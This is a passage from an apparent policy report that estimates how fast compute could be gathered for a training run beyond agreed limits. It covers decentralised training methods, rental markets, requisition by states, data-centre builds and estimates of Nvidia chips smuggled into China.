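*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 billion bits per second, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have allowed. In a simulation with eight data centres, the paper's method needed 0.84 billion bits per second, where ordinary training needed 198 billion. In real training runs, its benchmark scores averaged 64.1%, against 64.4% for ordinary training.

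These tests used professionally run machines belonging to one company, so they are better evidence about distributed training by a large operator than about training by volunteers. They also show that Decoupled DiLoCo can add nodes during a run. In one experiment, four nodes trained throughout and twelve more joined from time to time. The run took 62% as long as it would have with the four nodes alone, compared with 80% for ordinary training with the same nodes joining and leaving. A project using this method could therefore start training while still gathering chips, and add the rest as they arrived.

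### The cost in quality

DiLoCo's early tests, which seemed to show almost no penalty for training over slow connections, did not hold total compute fixed as the number of nodes grew. With 64 nodes instead of eight, the 150-million-parameter model used eight times as much compute and text, but its perplexity improved only from 15.02 to 14.96.

Charles and colleagues made the comparison more carefully. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters on one, two, four and eight nodes with H = 30. They gave models of the same size the same total amount of text and tuned the settings separately for each combination. They used the resulting patterns to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters. The table shows the change in loss compared with ordinary training. Loss is the prediction error that training is meant to reduce.

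| Parameters | 2 nodes | 4 nodes | 8 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

These percentages look tiny, but loss falls so slowly with extra compute that even 1% is expensive to win back. Charles and colleagues fitted a formula in which loss is proportional to

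N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

where N is the number of parameters and M the number of nodes. Going from one node to eight raises loss by about 2.4%. A developer could make up for that with a model 28% larger. Since the amount of text grows along with the model, compute rises with the square of its size, or about 1.6 times.

Epoch AI puts the same penalty at 1.5 times for each eightfold increase in nodes and extrapolates it to 10,000 nodes. Going from one node to 10,000 takes about 4.4 eightfold increases (8^4.4 ≈ 10,000), and 1.5^4.4 is about 6, so a run on 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much compute as a central run to produce an equally good model. Using the fitted formula instead gives almost nine times. Rahman (May 2026), a modelling study, likewise concludes that large runs split among small sites are feasible at several times the cost of a central run.

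Epoch AI calls its own extrapolation to 10,000 nodes naive, and the evidence behind it is thin. Charles and colleagues never used more than eight nodes, and they used only four on their largest models. The penalty might be smaller than the extrapolation suggests, because it shrinks as models grow. At 2.4 billion parameters, training on eight nodes took only about 1.25 times the compute of ordinary training, by the same kind of conversion. But that trend is also hard to project. The curves that Charles and colleagues fitted for each number of nodes imply that four nodes should have beaten ordinary training at 10 billion parameters, but they did slightly worse. That was only a fourfold extrapolation in model size, and it got the direction wrong, so a 1,250-fold extrapolation in the number of nodes is little more than a guess.

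The sixfold figure also leaves out the penalty for splitting a batch among many nodes. According to the fitted formulas, the best batch size grows only with about the cube root of the number of nodes. With 10,000 nodes, the best batch would be 23 times larger than with one, so each node would process less than a four-hundredth as much text per step. It would finish its H steps much sooner and then have to wait for the connection again. The nodes could communicate less often, which harms the model, or use a batch larger than the best one, which wastes compute.

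The methods would still help the thousand offices. If the offices exchanged every 100 steps and sent 4-bit numbers, they would calculate for 360 seconds and then exchange for 24, so their chips would be working 94% of the time instead of 3.6%. At Epoch AI's rate, a thousand nodes would need almost four times the compute to reach the same quality. The 8,000 scattered chips would therefore be worth about 2,000 chips in the hall, compared with 290 when they exchanged everything after every step.

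This also complicates thresholds set in FLOP. The offices would pass 10^24 FLOP in about four days, nearly as soon as the hall, but their model would be only about as good as one the hall could train with a quarter of that compute. These thresholds apply to the number of calculations, so the same limit is stricter for a scattered run than for a central one.

### Runs over the internet

The best-documented training runs over the internet are INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect trained in 2024, and Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI and its collaborators described in March 2026 as the largest so far. The FLOP figures below use a standard estimate of six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

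| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| Training compute | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Chips per node | 8 H100s | At least 8 B200s |
| Nodes contributing at once | Up to 14 | Up to 20, on average 16.9 |
| Steps between exchanges (H) | 100 | 30 |
| Work per round | 38 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Exchange per round | 7–8 minutes | 70 seconds |
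| Share of time calculating | 82–84% | 94.5% |

INTELLECT-1 used only DiLoCo and 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI puts each exchange at 7 minutes and Lidin and colleagues put it at 8.3, so the last row gives a range. Covenant-72B spent a much smaller share of its time on exchanges, even though its model was seven times larger, mainly because SparseLoCo compresses heavily.

Anyone with suitable machines could join Covenant-72B without being vetted in advance. The organisers relied instead on Gauntlet, a system that uses a blockchain to coordinate and reward participants. In each round, a validator applies some of the submitted updates to the model and checks whether its predictions improve on a small sample of text. If an update helps more on random text than on the text its sender was supposed to use, the sender gets a negative score, because it may have copied somebody else's work. The system also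 scales down unusually large updates so that no participant can dominate the average. About 24 participants were active at a time for 20 places, so that others could replace anyone who left, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. Participation was still lower than planned, and the organisers had to lengthen the training schedule to get through all the text.

Each participant needed eight B200s to join, a steep requirement for an open project. At ChinaTalk's rate of 2.5 H100s per B200, that is 20 H100e, so a single participant would have exceeded the limit of 16 H100e outside monitored facilities in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. The whole run used about half the compute at which that agreement's ban begins.

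The 94.5% is the share of time set aside for calculation, and it overstates the run's efficiency. In each 20-minute window, a participant processed about 11.8 million tokens, which takes roughly 5 × 10^18 FLOP. Eight B200s at full speed could do almost five times that much in the same time, so utilisation during the windows was about 21%. At the average level of participation, the whole run would have taken around 80 days and used about 27,000 H100e-days. That is about twice what a cluster at 40% utilisation would need for the same FLOP, without counting any loss of quality.

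The exchange time is also hard to reconcile with the connection speeds that Lidin and colleagues give, which are at most 500 million bits per second for downloads and 110 million for uploads. At those speeds, downloading twenty 2-gigabyte updates would take more than ten minutes, and the chips would be calculating only about 60% of the time. Either the participants had faster connections, or the limit applied to each chip separately. In both cases, the 94.5% figure applies to a better connection than an ordinary office line shared by eight chips.

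Covenant-72B was competent by the standards of 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, slightly ahead of Meta's Llama 2 70B at 65.6% and K2, a centrally trained model of similar size, at 65.5%. It did a little worse than both on some tests of common sense. Llama 2 was trained on nearly twice as much text, but Covenant-72B's text may have been better, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. Earlier decentralised models did far worse. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, and a checkpoint of Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from Nous Research, scored 24.2%, which is no better than guessing among four answers.

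### Reinforcement learning

INTELLECT-2, also from Prime Intellect, involved many more machines, with more than 800 nodes taking part. Epoch AI calls it the largest decentralised reinforcement learning run as of December 2025. It started from QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters.

Reinforcement learning can use machines that are far apart because most of the work is generating attempts at problems, and the machines that do this send back only text and scores. Each machine needs only enough memory to run the model. If one disconnects, the project loses only a few attempts and the other machines keep working.

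Most of the data goes the other way, as updated parameters sent to the machines that generate attempts. At 16 bits per parameter, a new copy of a 32-billion-parameter model is 64 gigabytes, which takes almost nine minutes to download at a billion bits per second. The machines can keep generating attempts during the download, because training still succeeds when the attempts come from a version of the model that is two to five steps old.

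Generating attempts also takes up a larger share of the chips' time than of the FLOP. Working out corrections takes about twice as many operations as running the same text through the model once. But a model writes one token at a time, and the chips must fetch its parameters from memory again for each one, so they spend much of their time waiting for data. INTELLECT-2 shifted the balance further toward generation by discarding groups of attempts that had all scored the same, since the model can't learn anything from them. Its scattered machines used four times as much compute as the ones that did the training.

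The training nodes still had to exchange corrections, and the project had to start with a capable model. Reinforcement learning therefore makes scattered chips most useful to someone who starts from a model that anyone can download. A project that has to train its own model from scratch (pretraining) first faces all the drawbacks described above. Prime Intellect itself ran INTELLECT-3, a larger project of the same kind, in a central cluster.

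### How fast decentralised runs are growing

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised pretraining runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. The compute used in the largest decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while that used in the largest runs overall was growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years.

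The gap has since widened. GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, used an estimated 2,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Growth from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B was also slower than the trend of 20-fold a year. Compute increased eightfold in about 15 months, or roughly fivefold a year. Two runs are too few to establish a new rate, but at fivefold a year, decentralised training would not be gaining on the frontier. At 20-fold a year, a run of about 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, would be expected around March 2027.

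Epoch AI does not expect slow connections to stop this growth. It calculates that INTELLECT-1's network could have trained a model eight times larger by using 4-bit numbers and sending only a quarter of the changes. Training that model on eight times as much text would take 64 times the compute. Streaming could allow another fourfold increase in compute, to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Covenant-72B, a model seven times larger than INTELLECT-1 but trained on only slightly more text, has since confirmed part of this. The calculation covers only connections, and somebody would still have to supply the extra chips. Epoch AI thinks decentralised projects are unlikely to match the frontier this decade, mainly because it doubts that enough owners would lend their machines.

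## How fast existing compute can be reassigned, rented or pooled

Chips that are already running need no delivery or installation, so using them is the quickest way to gather compute. An owner with a working training cluster can probably switch it to a new run within days. Renting thousands of connected chips took from a few weeks to several months in 2026. The fastest-growing volunteer project on record took about six weeks to reach its peak, and its machines were unsuitable for training large models.

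### Reassigning an owner's chips

Laboratories do not publish how long it takes to move a cluster from one job to another, but saving and stopping the current job and loading the new one is quick. Meta needs 10 minutes to restart a run on 100,000 chips after a failure, and loading a different, tested program onto the same chips should take about as long. Starting a new run with an untested program would more realistically take a few days, because engineers have to find the faults in it.

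Much of a leading laboratory's compute is not used to serve customers. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, most of it spent on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. The head of OpenAI's Stargate data centre team has said that the company's models are essentially always in training, according to the journalist Muppidi. Such companies already have training clusters and the staff to run them, and would need to divert very little of their compute. Ten thousand H100s, enough for 10^25 FLOP in a month, are about 0.6% of the 1.7 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI attributed to OpenAI in December 2025.

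How much an owner loses by reassigning compute depends on whose work it interrupts. Anthropic's revenue was about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, based on quarterly figures in *Anthropic, Amended*, an investor newsletter (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). That works out to at least $5.50 for each dollar of compute that served customers. Ten thousand H100s rented for about $20 million a month in October 2026, so taking that many away from paying customers for a month could cost a company like Anthropic more than $100 million in revenue. Taking them from research would only delay other projects.

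Owners cannot always combine all their compute. SpaceX, which acquired the AI developer xAI in February 2026, had trouble connecting its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to two other sites more than 10 miles away, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Bloomberg attributed the trouble to signal delays, an ageing network and a mixture of Nvidia chip generations. The network and mixed chips are more likely to have been the main causes than distance, because Nvidia's run between Chicago and Virginia lost little speed. Even so, Colossus 1 alone held more than 220,000 chips, far more than most of the runs considered here would need.

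SpaceX leased the site to Anthropic, and an owner has to get leased chips back before it can reassign them. Either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's stock market filing, quoted by Willison (2026). Cape Fear Advisors adds that neither side can give notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other. If SpaceX had wanted the chips for a training run in November 2026, it would have had to wait until at least early April 2027 or break the contract.

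### Davidson's "dry tinder"

Easy reassignment is a problem for any agreement that allows large amounts of compute for some purposes and forbids it for others. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, proposes such an agreement between the United States and China. From about 2030, the two countries would pause progress in AI software just before an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. The stock of chips would keep growing for permitted uses, including research on making AI safer.

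Tom Davidson objects, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, that these chips would make things much worse if the deal broke down. Total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A 100-fold increase would therefore make it about 25 times as fast, and a 10,000-fold increase about 600 times as fast. An explosion that would take a year at the start of the pause would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

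These figures are rough. *Plan A* (Larsen 2026), a post on further research from the AI Futures Project, estimates that cutting compute tenfold would slow an intelligence explosion sixfold, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. Across that range, the explosion in 2033 would take between six days and a month. Extending the rule over a 10,000-fold increase in compute is speculative, because nobody has observed an intelligence explosion at any scale.

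The objection is much better supported on reassignment. The time to gather, *g*, would be close to zero, because the chips would already be running and connected. A party that broke the deal would also have better software, since the plan requires companies to publish new algorithms, including those judged too dangerous to use. The problem would exist even without an intelligence explosion. Suppose a rule banned training above 10^24 FLOP but let a company keep a million H100s for its customers. If the company could use them all for one run at 40% utilisation, it would pass the limit in 42 minutes.

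Plan A relies on deterrence. The United States would put its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, where the other side could destroy them, and each country's chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other to keep working. Davidson doubts that a government could detect a violation and destroy the chips quickly enough. He worries more that the government would choose not to destroy them, because it would lose its own data centres too and could join the race instead.

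Davidson leans towards having countries cap chips and let software advance slowly, rather than the reverse, though he is unsure which approach is safer overall. Larsen accepts that limiting compute could answer the objection and would be easier to enforce. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and large models whose reasoning people can read may be safer than smaller ones whose reasoning they cannot. Davidson's best argument for starting with a cap is that governments could add chips later, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy valuable data centres.

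### Rental contracts

A project without its own chips can rent them from a large cloud company or from a "neocloud", a smaller company that specialises in AI chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, a market report from spring 2026, groups rentals by length.

On-demand customers pay by the hour and can stop at any time. Suppliers seldom change on-demand prices, so in a shortage the chips run out before the price has risen far. Spot rentals use capacity that would otherwise be idle, and the supplier can usually take it back at short notice. SemiAnalysis puts both in the same category as contracts of under three months.

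Reserved contracts give a customer a fixed number of chips for three months to about three years. Suppliers negotiate them privately and generally prefer terms of at least a year. Long-term contracts run for four or five years and mostly go to leading laboratories, which take 50 or 100 megawatts at a time (roughly 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips). Suppliers may not have built these clusters yet, and the laboratories often influence their design.

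Renting compute quickly costs extra. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026. Its filing, as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, says this compute cost significantly more than comparable compute on multi-year contracts, and names it as one of two main reasons for a $567 million operating loss that quarter.

### Prices and waiting times in 2026

The table's October prices come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and its late-November B200 and B300 prices come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). SpaceX's prices come from a SemiAnalysis client report, as described in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* by the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体.

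| Chip | Date | Price per chip-hour | Type of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contracts |
| H100 | October 2026 | $2.74 | Actual neocloud deals |
| H100 | October 2026 | $3.53 | Median advertised price |
| H200 | November 2026 | About $5 | SpaceX's offer for a cluster of about 50,000, from early 2027 |
| B200 | November 2026 | $9.52 | Market estimate |
| B300 | November 2026 | $10.85 | Market estimate |
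| Blackwell chips | November 2026 | $10–12 | Small clusters from SpaceX, previously $15–15.50 |

At $2.74 per chip-hour, the 29,000 chip-days needed for 10^24 FLOP would cost about $1.9 million, rising to $19 million for 10^25 FLOP and $190 million for 10^26 FLOP. These sums leave out staff, data, failed attempts and any minimum contract length, but they suggest that a moderately rich organisation could afford to exceed the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Finding a supplier that has enough connected chips and is willing to serve the customer would be harder.

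In spring 2026, on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of chip. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 connected H100s or H200s, half the suppliers it asked had none. Customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September, so a newcomer faced a wait of around five months. A customer who found 64 H100s would still have needed 15 months to reach 10^24 FLOP.

The market had loosened by late November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply in the preceding weeks. Other figures still show a tight market, though. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, citing the data company Silicon Data, reported that spot prices for the B200 were 28% higher in November than in May, while prices for 24-month contracts had risen only 14%. Both reports could be right if prices climbed for most of the half-year and then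 began to slip. The faster rise in spot prices suggests that customers were paying a growing premium for chips they could use at once.

SpaceX's H200 offer is the best evidence of how large a cluster a customer could get at fairly short notice in late 2026. Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on these chips, so SpaceX was looking for a new customer to start in early 2027, a wait of roughly one to four months. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so 50,000 of them could do 10^25 FLOP in six days and 10^26 in about two months. However, there is no sign that SpaceX would rent out such a cluster for only six days, and any supplier may first check who the customer is.

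### Taking over a whole cluster

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX for Colossus 1 is the clearest recent case of a laboratory taking over a large existing cluster. Anthropic needed compute urgently. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company's revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80-fold in early 2026, when it had planned for tenfold, and that it had imposed usage limits that frustrated customers. On 6 May, Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that the company would get the site's entire capacity, more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts, within the month.

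SpaceX's filing gives a slightly slower schedule, with capacity increasing through May and June at a reduced fee. That puts the time from announcement to full use at four to eight weeks, excluding the earlier negotiations. If every chip was at least as fast as an H100, the site could do 10^26 FLOP in under two weeks.

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX shows that a laboratory can start using hundreds of thousands of chips within two months. It is weaker evidence that all of them could train one model that soon. Anthropic said the chips would serve its subscribers, which requires less communication between chips than training does, and SpaceX had reportedly struggled with the site's network and its mix of chips.

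Larger additions took longer. The companies kept amending their agreements until October, and delivery of all the contracted compute was due in December, at about $3.1 billion a month, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026). Similarly, when OpenAI signed a $38 billion agreement with Amazon in November 2025, the companies said OpenAI would start using Amazon's existing data centres immediately, but the full capacity would arrive by the end of 2026.

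Both customers were famous companies with billions of dollars to spend. An unknown customer asking for a hundred thousand chips could expect to wait longer for an answer, and a barred customer should be refused.

### Pooling volunteers' machines

Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, is the largest volunteer computing project so far. It turned to the coronavirus at the end of February 2020, and people all over the world offered their computers. The network passed 10^18 FLOP per second in late March and peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 in mid-April, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. Epoch AI calculates what it could have done at that speed in 100 days:

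2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-4. About 6,100 H100s running at 40% utilisation could supply it, and renting them would cost around $40 million at October 2026 prices.

The volunteers' machines could not have trained GPT-4, however. Each computer in Folding@home works on its own piece of a simulation and returns the result without contacting the others. Training a large model requires machines to exchange far too much data for home connections. By the common rule of thumb of about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would suit a model with about 420 billion parameters. One copy would fill the memory of 280 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each, and most cards in 2020 had less.

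Training a smaller model would not have solved the problem. A 1.5-billion-parameter model, small enough for one such card, would have to train on about 2,300 trillion tokens to use that much compute, around 160 times as much text as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. Nobody has since trained a model of GPT-4's size on home machines, even with low-communication methods. Epoch AI uses the calculation only to estimate how much compute volunteers might contribute.

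Epoch AI's higher estimate is based on Bitcoin, whose network pays people to contribute machines. In late 2025 the network performed about 943 million trillion hashes (the calculations used in mining) per second. Epoch AI multiplied this by the cost of adding such capacity to value the equipment at about $30 billion. The same money would pay for a gigawatt-scale AI data centre that could do a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Mining machines cannot train AI models, because they are built for a single calculation. Bitcoin also took more than 15 years to attract this much equipment, so it is weak evidence that anyone could pool frontier-scale compute quickly.

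Today's pooled training networks are tiny in comparison. In December 2025 Epoch AI named Covenant AI's Templar as the largest active one, at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second. That figure looks about ten times too high, because at that speed Templar would have trained Covenant-72B in six days, not the roughly 80 implied by its participants' hardware. A speed of about 7 × 10^16 FLOP per second fits the run much better. It also fits Epoch AI's conclusion that pooled networks could grow between 30-fold, to the size of Folding@home, and 3,000-fold, to the size of Bitcoin.

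At 7 × 10^16 FLOP per second, a pool would take about five and a half months to reach 10^24 FLOP. Recruiting more owners would shorten this, but Covenant-72B paid participants and still attracted fewer than its organisers had planned for. Folding@home's six weeks is therefore an optimistic figure for an unauthorised run, which would struggle to find as many volunteers as Folding@home did during a pandemic, for a cause that almost everybody supported.

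### Requisition by a state

A government may be able to order private owners to hand over their compute. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to make companies put defence contracts ahead of other work and to allocate materials, services and facilities. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, published by Epoch AI, report that the government invoked the act more than 100 times during the COVID-19 pandemic and suggest that it could also be used to requisition power supplies. But Congress let the act's original requisition powers lapse in 1953, so the government would have to rely on priority orders and allocation, or on another law. It is uncertain how far those powers would cover whole data centres. China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 is more direct, allowing the state to requisition civilian property once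 it has ordered a mobilisation.

The US seizure of steel mills in 1952 gives some idea of how quickly a government could take over a working AI cluster. On 8 April, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's mills to prevent a strike. The takeover began within hours, and the companies' managers stayed on to run the mills. The Supreme Court ruled it unlawful on 2 June, 55 days later. If the staff of a seized cluster also cooperated, a new training run could start within days. If a court again took 55 days to rule, a 29-day run would already have finished.

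Combining clusters from different companies would take much longer, because engineers would have to connect the sites and make different chips and software work together. Berg and Ho point out that very large runs also need smaller trial runs first, which extra money would not speed up much. They estimate that putting existing American compute under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times the compute it would otherwise have, and move progress in scale forward by about a year.

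Their full national project would also buy chips, with assumed spending of up to $244 billion a year, the same share of the US economy as the Apollo programme at its peak. By the end of 2027 it would have 27 million H100e and could do a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in about 100 days, over 200 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. These figures are consistent if the run uses 8-bit numbers. The number of chips no longer looks extreme. At current growth rates the United States may have about that many by the end of 2026, although they belong to many owners and most are busy.

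Power would be a bigger obstacle than Berg and Ho suggest. They estimate that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, but seem to assume that a chip at 40% utilisation draws only 40% of its full power. Chips draw a lot of power even while they wait for data. At full power the project would need about 18 gigawatts, more than three times New York City's average consumption.

Whether a government-ordered run is unauthorised depends on which rules apply. If the order is lawful and no treaty forbids the run, it is authorised, even if the chips' owners object. If a court later strikes down the order, as in the steel case, the government had no right to use the machines, but the model may already exist. If the government has joined an agreement like the one drafted by Scher and colleagues, a run above 10^24 FLOP is unauthorised under it even when domestic law requires companies to help, and it would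 be up to other states to stop the run.

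## How fast new compute can be bought, diverted or built

A project that cannot get enough working chips has to add new ones. It also needs servers to hold the chips, a building, electricity and a network. Engineers then have to test the whole system. The table gives rough times for large American projects in 2025 and 2026.

| Stage | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Making and packaging the chips | 4–6 months, plus any wait for a place in the queue |
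| Assembling the servers | A few weeks to 3 months |
| Power | 1–7 years for a large new grid connection; months for mobile generators |
| Building | 1–2 years for a new one; a few months to convert an old one |
| Installing and networking | A few weeks to several months |
| Testing | Days to several weeks |

Companies work on several stages of a build at once, so it takes about as long as its slowest stage, which for large sites is usually getting power. The utility that serves northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, warned in 2024 that big new connections could take up to seven years.

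A buyer without a place in the queue may wait longest for the chips themselves. IFP, an American think tank, says the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC and the main memory suppliers report that all the core inputs are severely oversubscribed in 2026. Some customers have offered twice the regular price to secure supply.

### The fastest build and the typical one

In September 2024, Elon Musk announced that xAI had taken 122 days to bring a cluster of 100,000 H100s online in Memphis. Nvidia, which supplied the chips and the network, repeated the figure that October and added that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. The 122-day figure seems to be a fair measure of the work on site, though both companies had an interest in making the build look fast.

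The 122 days leave out some of the slowest stages, though. Nvidia had to make the chips first. xAI moved into an empty appliance factory instead of building one, and it ran mobile gas generators instead of waiting for grid power. The regional power authority didn't approve a 150-megawatt supply until November 2024, two months after Musk's announcement.

Gigawatt sites take longer. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, construction began in June 2024 and the first racks arrived about a year later, with the full 1.2 gigawatts planned for mid-2026. Epoch AI surveyed such projects in late 2025 and expected them to take between one and about three and a half years from the start of construction to the first gigawatt.

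Most unauthorised projects would not need a site that large. A gigawatt is enough for about 480,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, equivalent to 1.2 million H100s. Ten thousand H100s are enough for 10^25 FLOP in a month. At the Memphis cluster's ratio of power to chips, they would draw about 15 megawatts, which many data centres and factories already have. For a run of this size, the time needed to gather the compute depends mainly on how quickly the chips can be obtained.

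### Chips smuggled into China

The best-measured case of buyers gathering compute despite a ban is the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, which breaches US export rules. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of smuggling. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts that on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate he believed it was happening.

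Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That was about 3% of the world's AI compute. About 480,000 H100e of the total arrived in 2025, an average of 40,000 a month. The figures cover only hardware that physically entered the country.

Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a user in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total from both ends. For the first estimate, it added up twelve publicly alleged cases from indictments and news investigations, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up almost 90% of that total: servers worth $2.5 billion that US prosecutors accuse people at the American manufacturer Supermicro of diverting, and about 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed, a Singaporean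 data centre company.

Epoch AI then guessed that investigators and journalists had detected about 25% of the smuggling, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Dividing 282,000 H100e by 25% would give 1.1 million. Epoch AI's median estimate is only 530,000 because it first reduces the alleged total to account for errors and for chips that may never have reached China.

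The second estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China by their sales. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in total. Epoch AI also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, which raises the total to nearly 150,000. Its full model, which allows sales to vary between vendors and covers both years, gives a median of 700,000 H100e.

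Epoch AI averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to the first. The combined interval starts at 290,000, above the separate intervals' lower bounds of 180,000 and 230,000. Averaging cancels errors only where they are independent, but both estimates rely partly on the same cases, so the combined interval is probably too narrow. The detection rate matters more, because if investigators had found 80% of the smuggling rather than 25%, the total would be less than a third as large.

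C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 diverted shipments from 2023 to 2025 in a six-month window of government records. They were worth about $13.4 million, about half a percent of the value in the Supermicro case alone, which suggests that little of the diverted compute shows up in official records. C4ADS writes that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

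### How the estimates compare

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the first estimate of this kind. CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training compute that China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%. The table gives medians in H100e, with 90% intervals in brackets.

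| | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 (from CNAS) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The figures in the first two rows for 2024 differ because ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips as an H100, whereas about a third of the chips in the CNAS model are older A100s. The ChinaTalk and Epoch AI figures for 2025 also differ mostly because of chip types. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the smuggled chips were from the newer Blackwell generation, because the Financial Times found that the Blackwell B200 was the most sought-after and most widely available model.

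The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for its resale estimate. A single new case can also change any of them substantially. The Supermicro allegations raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

Two accounts of smuggling in 2025 measure speed more directly. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of AI chips entered China illegally between April and July, when the United States was blocking sales of the H20. One seller reportedly handled almost $400 million of this. Epoch AI converts the total to about 24,000 chips or 44,000 H100e, which is roughly 15,000 H100e a month. US prosecutors allege that $510 million of Supermicro servers reached China in April and May alone. At the average mix of chips in that case, this is about 29,000 H100e. Some of these servers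 may be included in the Financial Times's total, so the two amounts cannot be added together.

These speeds may overstate how fast an effort that every country forbids could get chips. Reselling the chips is legal inside China, as Epoch AI points out, so vendors there can advertise and buyers can shop around. Under a worldwide agreement, both an unauthorised project and anyone selling it chips would be breaking the law.

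### Megaspeed and other news from late 2026

Megaspeed bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which is generally legal. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025 (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). US officials suspect that some of the chips ended up in China, but Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

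When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it found about 86,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the rest, but it didn't give a number. But two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026).

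The US Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list and federal agents inspected the company in person. Even so, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025, according to Malaysian trade records cited by Bloomberg.

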